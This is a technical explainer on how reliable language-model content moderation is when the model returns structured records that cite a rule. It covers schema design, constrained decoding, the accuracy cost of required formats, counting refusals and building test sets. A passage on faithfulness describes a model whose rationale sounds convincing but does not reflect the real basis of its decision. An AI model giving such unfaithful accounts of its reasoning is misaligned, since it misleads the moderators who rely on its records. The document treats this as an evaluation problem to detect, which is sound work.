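# Reliability of structured, rule-citing content moderation decisions by language models

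## What a rule-citing moderation record contains and what can go wrong in it

Content moderation means deciding whether a post, comment or message breaks the rules of the service that hosts it. A large language model can do part of this work from a written policy, which contains the rules with their definitions and exceptions. The service's operator gives the model the policy and the content, and can ask for either a yes-or-no decision or a record with fixed fields. A typical record holds the decision, the rule applied, the severity of the violation and a rationale (a short explanation for a human reader). Some records add a confidence, the probability that the decision is right.

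A moderator who receives a rule-citing record can look up the rule and compare the stated reason with the post. This helps only if the fields are true, and one can be false while the others are true. For example, a model may make the right decision but cite the wrong rule, or give a sensible reason that did not affect the decision.

### From trained categories to written policies

An older moderation classifier works with a fixed list of categories, such as toxicity or sexual content. Its developers label thousands of examples under a policy and train the model on them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier itself is never given that policy. It learns whatever separates the safe examples from the unsafe ones, and developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. Perspective, the widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, is of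 this type. It can score a comment for toxicity, but it cannot name which of a forum's rules the comment breaks, because it has no access to them.

In the simplest form of policy-based moderation, which Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) describe in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, the model receives the written policy in the prompt with each text it classifies. To change the rules, the operator edits the policy. Their sample policy on hate speech gives each category a code, from HS0 for text that is not hateful to HS3 for hateful language inside a passage that is harmless as a whole. Within each category, it lists exclusions before inclusions. The codes make citation practical because a model can answer "HS3" and a reader can look up what HS3 covers. Willner and Chakrabarti also found that the models of the time lost track of longer instructions, and real policies are long.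 Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's.

In an early large test, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024, *Watch Your Language*) used GPT-3.5 to moderate comments from 95 Reddit communities, each with its own rules and moderators. For each community, they gave the model the community's description and rules, then submitted 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that moderators had left up. They prompted the model to return a rule-citing record as a JSON object (a text format in which every value has a named field) with five fields: whether to remove the comment, the text of the rules broken, the numbers of those rules, a rating from 1 to 5 of how serious the violation was, and an explanation.

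GPT-3.5's decisions matched the moderators' on 63.7% of comments in the median community. Median precision, the share of comments flagged by the model that moderators had removed, was 83%. Median recall, the share of removed comments that the model flagged, was 39.8%. Accuracy ranged from 81.5% in a community about films to 38.5% in one where experts answer science questions. The moderators' own decisions account for part of the disagreement. When two raters reviewed the errors in a world news community, they agreed with the model's decision on 48% of the comments that it had flagged and the moderators had left up. Missing context accounts for another part. In a later sample of live decisions, adding the parent comment to the prompt corrected 35% of the errors on replies.

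Kumar and colleagues scored only the decision. They used the rule fields to count how many rules the model cited, and found that it cited 467 of the 562 at least once. This count measures how widely the citations ranged, not whether the cited rule was the right one for the comment.

In 2025 developers released open models built to judge content against a given policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform the model, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

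*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. A model that has learned a general idea of hate speech may apply that idea and ignore the policy in the prompt. To prevent this, the developers use Contradictory Example Training. For each harm area, they write a moderate policy and four variants, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas, they add variants that drop a single definition or protected group. They then label the same posts under every variant, so one post can violate one policy and be acceptable under another. The model has to use the policy text to get every label right, because the correct label can't always be determined from the post alone.

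The resulting 9-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 91% for hate speech and 73% for harassment on posts and policies absent from its training data. The developers produced most of the labels themselves with the help of a GPT-4 tool, so the figures need outside confirmation. The method also assumes policies clear enough that independent readers almost always agree, and the developers tested it only in English.

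CoPE outputs a single token, 1 or 0, without citing a rule or giving a reason. Chakrabarti and colleagues list explanations as future work. Its May 2026 successor, Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, keeps the binary output, and according to its documentation, policies that combine several labels will fail. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, classes the successor as a "bring-your-own-policy" model and recommends it where speed and cost matter. To get a citation from a model with binary output, an operator would have to run it once for each rule and infer the citation from the run that returned 1. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a model that accepts a custom policy and can list the violated categories beside its verdict. In a slower mode, the model first writes a reasoning trace that applies the policy to the content.

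### A right record and several wrong ones

Take an invented forum with a very short policy:

- R1: no threats.
- R2: no insults aimed at a person.
- R3: no advertising.
- E1 (exception): members may quote abuse in order to report it.

A member posts: *He wrote to me "you are a worthless idiot". Can a moderator look at this?*

The forum's schema specifies the fields in a record and their permitted values: a decision (allow or remove), a citation (R1, R2, R3, E1 or none), a severity from 0 to 3, and one sentence of rationale. Here are four records, also invented, that a model might return.

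| Record | Decision | Cited rule | Severity | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | allow | E1 | 0 | The member quotes an insult in order to report it. |
| Malformed | probably fine | E1 | (missing) | The member quotes an insult in order to report it. |
| Wrong decision | remove | R2 | 2 | The post calls someone a worthless idiot. |
| Wrong rule | allow | none | 0 | The post contains no insult. |

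A reliable system needs five properties: valid form, a correct decision, a correct rule, consistency across repeated runs and a faithful explanation. A program can check much of this because the decision, the cited rule and the severity each take one of a few known values. It compares them with an answer key of labels that human reviewers have checked. For this post, the correct values are allow, E1 and 0. Kumar and colleagues asked for JSON so that a program could check the answers, since they made about 100,000 queries and could hardly have read every answer themselves.

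Suppose instead that the model replied in free text: "This looks like someone passing on a nasty message, so I would lean towards leaving it, although the language is insulting." A person can work out that this probably means allow under E1, but a program that searched for the word "insulting" would record R2. To score many such replies, the operator would need human readers or a second model to interpret them, and either would add errors. The rationale in a record is still free text, so scoring that field has the same problem.

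Valid form is the easiest property to check because it needs no answer key. It matters because software that expects allow or remove cannot act on the malformed record's "probably fine", even though a moderator would understand it. When Kumar and colleagues asked Llama 2, an open model from 2023, for a toxicity rating and an explanation, only 32% of its responses contained data that a program could parse. A record can also fit the schema and still be wrong, like the one that removes the post under R2.

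That record contains a well-documented type of error, which is mistaking the mention of an insult for its use. The member's post repeats the insult but doesn't direct it at anyone. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested models on experts' replies to hateful statements. These replies often repeat the hateful words in order to reject them. GPT-4 labelled 8.9% of the replies as hate speech, and Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20%. Across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies where it had also mistaken mention for use, compared with 4.5% of the others. Prompts that taught the distinction reduced the errors, which supports writing an exception such as E1 into the policy.

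GPT-4 is an old model, but studies from 2026 report the same error in other systems. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on labelled data misjudged tweets that quoted or mentioned hate. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) finds that systems that rely on a word list misjudge people who condemn misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) covers five open systems, including two current multilingual guard models (models trained specifically to classify content as safe or unsafe), and concludes that all five judge harm by the form of the words. These findings show that the mistaken removal is realistic, but they don't provide an error rate for the forum, whose policy explicitly states the exception.

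The record that allows the post and cites no rule is harder to catch because its decision is correct, so a test of decisions alone would count it as a success. But according to its rationale, the post contains no insult. If that is how the model read the phrase, it would also leave up a post that said "you are a worthless idiot" directly to another member. A record can also correctly cite E1 but wrongly remove the post. Majumdar and colleagues therefore examined decisions and citations separately. When one model labeled a post rude and another labeled it safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second tended to cite the exceptions.

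Consistency is a property of a set of records. If the operator submits the post ten times and receives the right record eight times and the mistaken removal twice, the outcome for the member depends on chance. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports that open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters rarely came close to full consistency on repeated multiple-choice questions, although developers often take it for granted. Moderation differs from answering exam questions, and larger models may do better, so an operator has to measure consistency on the system in use. *BELLS-O* (2026) measured it for content-moderation systems with five runs each. The runs used temperature 0, which minimises random variation, except where providers did not accept that setting.

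Changing the model version can also change the results. With the same prompts and comments, Kumar and colleagues saw median recall fall from 63% to 40% between two releases of GPT-3.5, while median precision rose from 75% to 83%. Consistency is not evidence of correctness, since a model that removes the member's post every time is fully consistent even if the post breaks no rule.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

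Suppose the forum's model returns the right record every time: allow, E1, severity 0, with the rationale that the member quotes an insult to report it. The form is valid, the decision and the rule match the answer key, and the runs agree. But suppose the model allowed the post because it contained the word "moderator", having learned in training that posts with this word are usually harmless complaints. Then the record has the first four properties but lacks the fifth, because the reasons given in the rationale, the quotation and the report, played no part in the decision.

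The defect would show in decisions on other posts. For example, the model might have removed "Can someone look at this?" under R2 and allowed "You are a worthless idiot, go and cry to a moderator", citing E1.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supply the standard terms. An explanation is plausible if a human reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is true of the model. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, so a faithful rationale in a moderation record gives the actual basis for the decision. An explanation can have either property without the other. The mistaken removal under R2 may well have a faithful rationale, because the model may have based its decision on the words "worthless idiot". A moderator could then see the mistake and correct it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful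 explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high. Their example is a judge who believes that an explanation shows how a model predicted reoffending.

There is some reason to expect language models to give plausible rationales whether or not they are true. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training on vast amounts of human writing rewards answers that resemble human ones. A reason that a careful moderator would give is such an answer, so a reader's approval is weak evidence that the rationale is true. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and hold that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who rate an explanation are rating its plausibility. They exclude human answer keys on the same ground, because these encode what the model should have done, while a faithful explanation has to describe what it did, including its errors.

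*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. On the forum, the operator could replace "moderator" with "someone" and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the rationale has left out something that mattered, assuming the new wording altered nothing else important to the model. If the decision stays the same, the operator has ruled out only one rival explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any method would prove faithful on every input, and proposed that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and kinds of input. The forum's operator could usefully measure how often, across many posts altered in this way, the decision depends on the feature that the rationale names.

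## Choosing the fields and getting valid output

An operator who wants citations and reasons from a model must first decide which fields will hold them and which values each field may take. OpenAI and AWS have published formats to start from. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with ROOST, gives three formats for that open model, which judges content against a supplied policy. AWS's *Content moderation* gives one structured format for Amazon's Nova models, in XML and JSON versions.

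### The documented formats

In OpenAI's simplest format, which is binary, the model returns only 1 for a violation or 0 for none. In the policy-referencing format, it also returns an identifier for the rule broken, such as H2.f, or null (JSON's marker for an empty value) if the content is acceptable. The fullest format adds a list of rule identifiers, a confidence level in words and a short rationale.

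| Format | Decision | Rule citation | If no rule is broken | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, binary | 0 or 1 | none | 0 | none |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, policy-referencing | 0 or 1 | one identifier | null | none |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, with rationale | 0 or 1 | one main identifier and a list | no example given | confidence, rationale |
| Amazon Nova | Yes or No | list of categories | C0 | explanation |

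OpenAI recommends the binary format where speed matters more than the reason for a decision. It also claims that gpt-oss-safeguard reasons more carefully when it has to give a rationale, but publishes no measurements to support this.

OpenAI bases its advice on policy length on what it calls early testing. The model can give reasonable output with a policy of about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but 400 to 600 seems to work best. For a longer policy with several categories, OpenAI suggests compressing each category to 300–600 tokens, including definitions and one or two examples each of content that breaks the rules and content that doesn't. Bluesky's policy is several times the recommended length, and Meta's is longer than 10,000 tokens.

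OpenAI also warns that adding policies to the prompt causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy", but doesn't say how large they are. An operator with many rules can put them all in one prompt and accept some loss of accuracy, or run the model once per policy area and merge the records. Separate runs cost more, and because each covers only one area, a program has to resolve any conflicts between areas. The operator can test both approaches on the same labelled posts to see which works better.

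Both formats differ from the output of a classifier with fixed categories. The endpoint described in OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation returns a true-or-false flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment or graphic violence. Like Perspective, it doesn't accept a policy from the operator, so nothing in its output corresponds to the invented forum's E1, the exception for quoting abuse to report it.

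### The choices behind a schema

A post can break two rules, for example by threatening a member and advertising a product. A field for a single rule is easier to score and to explain to the member, but it leaves out the other violation. A list can hold both, but an incomplete list still passes as valid because a schema can require a minimum number of entries but can't specify how many rules a particular post breaks. OpenAI's fullest format names a main rule and lists the others beside it.

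The operator also has to choose whether the model cites rules in free text or from a closed list of identifiers. In free text, a model can paraphrase a rule, merge two rules or cite one that the policy doesn't contain. With a closed list, a program only has to compare codes. The codes can be fine-grained. For example, H2.f identifies one clause in a section, which helps a reader more than H2 would but gives the model more ways to be wrong.

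Acceptable posts need an explicit value in the rule field. If the model omits the field, the program cannot tell whether the post breaks no rule or the model forgot the citation. OpenAI's null and Nova's C0 both solve this, but they give every acceptable post the same value. On the forum, the record for the member who reports an insult should cite E1, and null would lose that citation. One remedy is to number acceptable content as well, as OpenAI's own sample policies do. In its policy on dangerous activities for teenagers, DC0.b covers posts that explain why a viral challenge is dangerous. If the schema permits codes like this one, a reader can see which exception the model applied.

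Sometimes the model does not receive enough information to decide whether a post breaks a rule. For example, a reply may be friendly or abusive depending on the comment above it. BoundaryML's *structured outputs create false confidence* describes a more obvious case, in which software asks a model to extract the fields of a receipt and a user submits a picture of an elephant. If the schema has only receipt fields, the model cannot report the mismatch without breaking the schema. Similarly, if a decision field allows only Yes and No, the model cannot use it to report that it lacks the information to decide.

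OpenAI advises policy writers to include a route to manual review for ambiguous cases. A third decision value, "undecided", would mark those cases in the record. It should be separate from null, which means that the model found no violation, and from severity. OpenAI's sample spam policy tells the model to lower the severity by one level when a case is unclear, so a reader of the record cannot tell a mild violation from a doubtful one.

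The policy should state which rule takes precedence, because the record depends on it. OpenAI tells policy writers to do this, and its spam policy applies the most severe policy when spam also involves abuse or violence. The policy should also define what each exception covers. Suppose a forum member quotes an insult in order to report it, then adds "and he's an idiot himself". One careful reader could cite E1 and another R2. If the policy explicitly limits E1 to the quoted words, R2 is the correct citation. Without that explicit limit, the answer key's choice would be arbitrary, and the model would be marked wrong for choosing the other rule.

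A further field can hold a passage from the post as evidence. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which labels messages with codes, requires three fields for each label: a code, a sub-code and a span that the model must copy word for word from the message. A program can search the post for the span and reject a quotation that the model made up, but this check does not show that the passage supports the rule. In the mistaken removal on the forum, for example, the model could have quoted "worthless idiot" accurately. To cite E1, it would have to quote something like "He wrote to me", which marks the insult as someone else's. A reviewer can therefore use the field to see quickly how the model read the post.

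The last choice is whether to put the rationale before or after the decision. A model writes its output in order, so a rationale that follows the decision cannot have influenced it. OpenAI and AWS both put the rationale after the decision, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard first writes a reasoning trace in a separate channel, then the record. AWS advises operators to turn reasoning off for moderation to reduce delay, so Nova outputs Yes or No before writing any reasons. Separate tests are needed to show whether a trace improves or determines the decision.

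An operator who wants the model to give its reasons before its decision has to check that the output follows that order. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that GPT-3.5 put the answer before the reason in every one of its JSON-mode responses to a word puzzle. The model therefore answered without the step-by-step reasoning that the experiment was meant to allow.

### How constrained decoding works

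A prompt can ask for a format but cannot guarantee it. Constrained decoding can, within limits, because it intervenes while the model is writing. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the method with a parser that follows the output token by token:

1. The software turns the schema into a grammar, a formal description of every permitted output.
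2. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
3. The parser compares the text so far with the grammar and finds the tokens that can still lead to a permitted output.
4. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is known as masking. It then renormalises the rest, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 1.
5. The software selects a token from those that remain, adds it to the output and returns to step 2 until the record is complete.

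The method requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers did not offer in 2023. The providers now run the method themselves. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all compile an operator's JSON schema into a grammar of this kind.

Suppose the forum's model is about to fill in a record's rule field, where the schema permits only R1 and R2, and each identifier is one token. The model gives R1 a probability of 0.30 and R2 a probability of 0.15. The other 0.55 is on text the schema disallows. Masking rules out that text and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.45, so R1 rises to 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67 and R2 to 0.15 / 0.45 = 0.33. If the software always picks the most likely token, the record cites R1.

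That record doesn't show that more than half of the probability was on outputs the schema didn't permit. The missing 0.55 might have been on "neither", "unclear" or the start of a refusal. An operator who calculates confidence from the masked probabilities gets 0.67 for a rule to which the model originally gave less than a third. If the operator runs the model on its own hardware, it can log the total probability of the permitted options before masking and send records with a low total to a reviewer. A low total doesn't always mean the model favoured a different answer, because it may have been about to write "Rule 1" where the schema required R1.

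A better choice of values recovers some of the lost information. If the schema permits "undecided", and 0.40 of the 0.55 belonged to that value, the permitted total rises to 0.85. The probabilities become 0.47 for undecided, 0.35 for R1 and 0.18 for R2, so the most likely record now sends the post to a person.

Masking also distorts the output in a less obvious way, because it checks only whether the next token can lead to a permitted output, not how likely that output is as a whole. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a grammar for five-digit binary strings that permits all 16 strings starting with 1 but only one starting with 0, which is 00000. A model that assigns equal probability to all strings should produce 00000 once in 17 times. Under masking, it starts with 0 half the time and can then add only zeros, so it produces 00000 half the time. An exact correction would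 have to account for the total probability of all valid continuations at every step, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical.

A list of rule names can cause the same problem. Nova's sample policy includes a category called Non-Violent Crimes and uses C0 for no violation. If an operator limited the output to a closed list of these names, a model about to write "No violation" could produce "No", which is a permitted beginning, and then be able to complete it only as "Non-Violent Crimes". Short codes that do not resemble ordinary answers reduce this risk.

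A mismatch between tokens and the grammar can cause further errors, and *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that it could significantly lower accuracy. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical case in which a model would otherwise write "89,000", but the grammar forbids the comma and the model outputs "890000".

Constrained decoding can also fail to produce valid output. Geng and colleagues tested six constrained-decoding systems on roughly 10,000 schemas from real software. For schemas of 10 to 30 fields collected from GitHub, OpenAI's system accepted 30%, and its output was valid for 97% of those. XGrammar, an open system, accepted 91%, and its output was valid for 87% of those. On an official test suite, XGrammar allowed at least some invalid data in 38 of 45 categories. Outlines, another open system, often took 40 seconds to 10 minutes on schemas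 with features such as closed lists. These results date from early 2025 and most moderation records are small, so an operator may not have these problems, but it should still run a separate validator on every record.

The validator can also check that the fields are consistent with each other. For example, a record that allows a post but cites R2 and gives severity 3 contradicts itself, even though each value is permitted. JSON Schema can express such conditions, but providers support only parts of it. A few lines of ordinary code can do the same check.

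A closed list stops a model from citing a rule that doesn't exist, but the model can still choose the wrong rule from the list. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured valid output and correct content separately. The study tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading receipts and writing calls to software functions. The models produced valid output on 11 to 14 of the tasks without constraints, and on all 14 with them. The content also became more accurate. The accuracy score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.77 to 0.99 when XGrammar constrained its output. Some of the improvement came from fixing simple errors, such as prices that other models had written as text where the schema required numbers.

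Models still made errors of understanding under constraints. One task required two function calls, and the smallest model made only one with or without constraints. The output was valid because the schema required only at least one call. A similar moderation schema would accept a list that named only one of the two rules a post broke. On the same task, the 1-billion-parameter model made both calls and received full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A rationale field can also contain meaningless text and still satisfy a schema that requires a string.

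### What the format costs in accuracy

Researchers disagree about how much a required format reduces accuracy and where the loss arises. They have measured it mostly on mathematics, logic and data extraction, so any conclusion about moderation from their results is an inference.

The dispute began when Tam and colleagues compared free text with JSON, XML and YAML on five models of the time. Stricter formats generally gave worse results on arithmetic, letter puzzles and tracking shuffled objects. On classification, however, JSON mode did as well as the other methods in most cases and sometimes better. It considerably improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's choice among 49 medical diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduces errors in selecting one. Choosing a rule from a policy is closer to classification than to arithmetic, although a policy with exceptions also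 requires some reasoning.

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that develops structured generation and so has a commercial interest in the answer. He pointed out that the two conditions used different prompts. One JSON-mode prompt told the model that it "must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or giving the schema. When Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, structured output scored slightly higher on each: 78% against 77% on arithmetic, 77% against 73% on letters and 44% against 41% on shuffled objects. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, a post on dylancastillo.co, accepts Kurt's criticisms of the study but maintains that structured output can still hurt performance.

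Geng and colleagues repeated the three tasks on Llama 3.1 8B with Kurt's prompts and four constrained-decoding systems. No system did worse than the unconstrained model. The arithmetic score rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the system, and the best system gained about three points on every task.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it by keeping the prompt the same and switching constrained decoding on and off. On six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. In 36 of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, the effect appeared without enforcement. Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost almost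 no accuracy on average from the request or did better with it. Enforcing JSON was also safe for them, but enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on mathematics by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with placeholder text. An operator therefore cannot assume that the XML and JSON versions of a moderation prompt will perform alike.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on three open models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy only slightly, and improved it on two of them. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B. The gpt-oss-20b figure is noisier than the others, but it is of some interest here because gpt-oss-safeguard is a version of gpt-oss trained for moderation. The Llama result is hard to reconcile with the gains Geng and colleagues found on a model of the same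 family and size. The two studies used different tasks, prompts, schemas and software, and the effect of enforcement seems to depend on the whole combination.

Model size does not reliably predict the loss. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), one model that had failed completely without constraints reached 75% with them, while Hermes 4, with 405 billion parameters, fell from 92.5% to 35.0% on its first attempt. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models of under 3 billion parameters on short reasoning problems. Enforcing a schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. But many of the correct answers produced without enforcement were in records that software could not use. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell from 12.0% to 11.0%.

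Ray's calendar test is more worrying for an operator who monitors only validity. A 1.5-billion-parameter model turned 200 meeting requests into records with a date, time, duration and other fields. All its records were valid with and without enforcement, but enforcement reduced the share of correct ones from 91.5% to 48.0%. Almost all the errors were in the duration. One user asked for a 30-minute meeting, and the record listed 180 minutes. A wrong severity or rule code could pass validation in a moderation system in the same way.

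Several of these studies propose the same remedy of letting the model write in free text first and imposing the format afterwards. Lee and colleagues tried this with two calls, one to answer and one to reformat. Accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons with the single-call format and fell significantly in 2. Letting the model write a reasoning trace before the record improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and lowered it in 11. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a single call and turns the constraint on when the model produces a trigger token. gpt-oss-safeguard's separate channels similarly allow an operator to constrain only the record. In a two-call design, the operator should keep the first answer, since the second call can introduce errors.

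The evidence suggests that JSON output causes little or no loss in performance when a capable hosted model writes a short record. For a small open model, the possible loss is large enough to justify a test on the operator's own posts, using the same policy under three conditions: free text, requested JSON and enforced JSON.

### Counting refusals and broken records

Every test run contains some items without a usable record. A model may refuse to handle a post because it contains abuse, reach its output limit in the middle of the rationale, or return text that no program can parse. The service can also fail. OpenAI's moderation documentation says that a result may contain an error instead of scores, and advises developers to check for an error before reading the scores. These failures have different remedies, so the operator should count each kind separately, along with records that parse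 but violate the schema.

Some researchers leave failed outputs out of the accuracy figure. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, excludes outputs that reached the length limit and reports them separately. That is reasonable when the aim is to measure reasoning, but a moderation system still has to handle the post when the output is cut off.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 posts, 200 break a rule. The model refuses to judge 60 of those 200, and its records for 40 harmless posts are truncated or unparseable. Of the 900 valid records, 810 contain the right decision, including 126 of the 140 for violating posts.

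| Measure | Valid records only | All posts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 810 of 900 (90%) | 810 of 1,000 (81%) |
| Violating posts caught | 126 of 140 (90%) | 126 of 200 (63%) |

Dropping the failures raises accuracy by nine points and the share of violating posts caught by 27. The second increase is larger because the refused posts are violating ones. This would probably happen in practice too, since violating posts are the most likely to contain material that a model declines to discuss. Dropping failures also distorts comparisons between models, because a model that refuses the hardest posts can outscore one that attempts them all.

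The main score should therefore use all posts as its denominator and count a missing record as wrong. The operator can also report accuracy on valid records, to show whether errors come from the format or the judgement. A third figure measures outcomes after the system has handled any failures. If the forum leaves a post up whenever it has no record, the 40 harmless posts get the right outcome by default and the 60 refused ones stay visible, which brings the system to 850 correct outcomes out of 1,000. If it sends all 100 to moderators, they have 100 more posts to review.

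The choice of parser can matter more than the choice of model. Kurt scored one set of recorded answers to the letter puzzle in three ways. The score was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% when a second language model extracted the answers, and 61% with a more flexible pattern. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning rather than format, so they searched the raw text for an answer whenever the JSON failed to parse. An operator who does this in testing has to do it in live use as well, or the test results will include records that the live software would reject.

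Retries also need careful reporting. Hermes 4 went from 35.0% on its first attempt to 100% after rounds of repair, so a report that gives only the final figure leaves out the additional calls. Ray notes that retries help with malformed JSON but don't correct a wrong answer in a valid record, and recommends reporting the rate of valid records with wrong answers separately. Truncation is easier to prevent. OpenAI advises operators not to cap gpt-oss-safeguard's output where possible, because the reasoning trace uses tokens before the record begins, and to lower the reasoning effort if they need faster answers.

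Constrained decoding hides some failures without fixing them. A model that would otherwise have refused must still fill in the fields, so the output looks like an ordinary decision. When an operator turns on constrained decoding and validity rises to 100%, it should recheck the posts that previously produced refusals and score those records separately. If the schema permits "undecided", the operator should count that answer as neither an invalid record nor a correct decision, and report how often the model gives it.

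## Building a test set and scoring the decision

An operator needs a set of posts and an answer key to score the records that parse. Both can change the result as much as the choice of model. A model can look nearly perfect on posts that moderators have already flagged, yet flag more posts wrongly than correctly on ordinary traffic.

### Random and enriched samples

The simplest test set is a random sample of everything users post. It shows how the model would perform in practice, but it contains few violations. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, gathered 4.3 million English text posts from the social network Bluesky. Bluesky's moderation service had labelled only 26 of them as rude, 33 as threats and 202 as intolerant. To get at least 520 posts with each label, the researchers had to go back to a collection of 1.6 billion posts.

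The result is an enriched sample, one with violating posts deliberately added. It contains enough violations to show what a model misses, but their share is artificially high, which affects some scores.

Majumdar and colleagues used both kinds of sample in ModerationBench, a benchmark of about 4,000 Bluesky posts from March to December 2025. It has four subsets:

- Random posts are a uniform sample of public posts.
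- Moderated posts carry a label from Bluesky's moderation service, in equal numbers for nine labels such as porn, self-harm, rude and threat.
- Near-moderated posts have no label but closely resemble the moderated ones in text and images, so they may be violations that Bluesky missed.
- Safe posts come from verified organisations such as universities and news media, and test for false alarms.

The *ModerationBench* dataset card lists 988 near-moderated posts and 1,000 in each of the other subsets. The operator of the invented forum could build similar subsets from its own logs. It would also want a few dozen posts that quote an insult in order to report it, because a random sample might contain none.

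### Labelling the posts

Two members of Majumdar's team first labelled 100 posts separately, discussed their disagreements and wrote rules for difficult cases, such as artistic nudity and figurative threats. They then labelled the whole set independently. They judged each post's text and images together, but without the surrounding thread, so the benchmark can't measure errors caused by missing context.

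The first two annotators disagreed on 31 random posts, 120 near-moderated posts, 163 moderated posts and no safe posts. They settled 21 of the 31 disagreements on random posts by discussion, and a third annotator decided all the other cases. Most disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance or threats. The annotators were researchers and not professional moderators, which the team lists as a limitation.

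The percentage of posts on which two annotators agree can be misleading. If each flags 3% of posts at random, they will still agree on 94%, because both call nearly everything safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the two annotators flag fractions a and b of the posts, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance.

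Majumdar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.813, which follows from their other figures if each annotator flagged 30.2% of posts, the share finally judged unsafe. The annotators disagreed on 314 of 3,988 posts, so the observed agreement (p_o) is 0.921. The agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.302² + 0.698² = 0.578. Kappa is therefore (0.921 − 0.578) / (1 − 0.578) = 0.813.

The same calculation gives a lower kappa for the random posts. Annotators agreed on 96.9% of them, but if each annotator flagged 3% to 4% of the posts, kappa is between 0.47 and 0.60. The answer key is therefore less certain for the subset that best represents real traffic, so an operator should calculate kappa separately for each subset.

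Human agreement also limits what a score can show. In Chou and colleagues' test of rudeness, pairs of human judges (two researchers and Bluesky's moderators) agreed on 83% to 92% of posts, and the language models agreed with Bluesky's labels on 84% to 91%. When a model matches the reference labels about as often as people match each other, a slightly higher score may mean only that it reproduces the labeler's habits. The operator should keep both annotators' original labels, since the posts they disagreed on show where the policy needs clearer wording.

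### Precision, recall and F1

Three counts determine the usual scores for a decision: violating posts the model flags (correct flags), acceptable posts it flags (false alarms) and violating posts it leaves up (misses).

- Precision = correct flags / (correct flags + false alarms)
- Recall = correct flags / (correct flags + misses)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Plain accuracy is of little use on random traffic. The annotators judged 2.7% of ModerationBench's random posts unsafe, so a model that allowed everything would be 97.3% accurate but catch no violations, giving it a recall of zero. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, but it gives them equal weight, so a forum that considers a wrongful removal worse than a missed insult should look at precision and recall separately.

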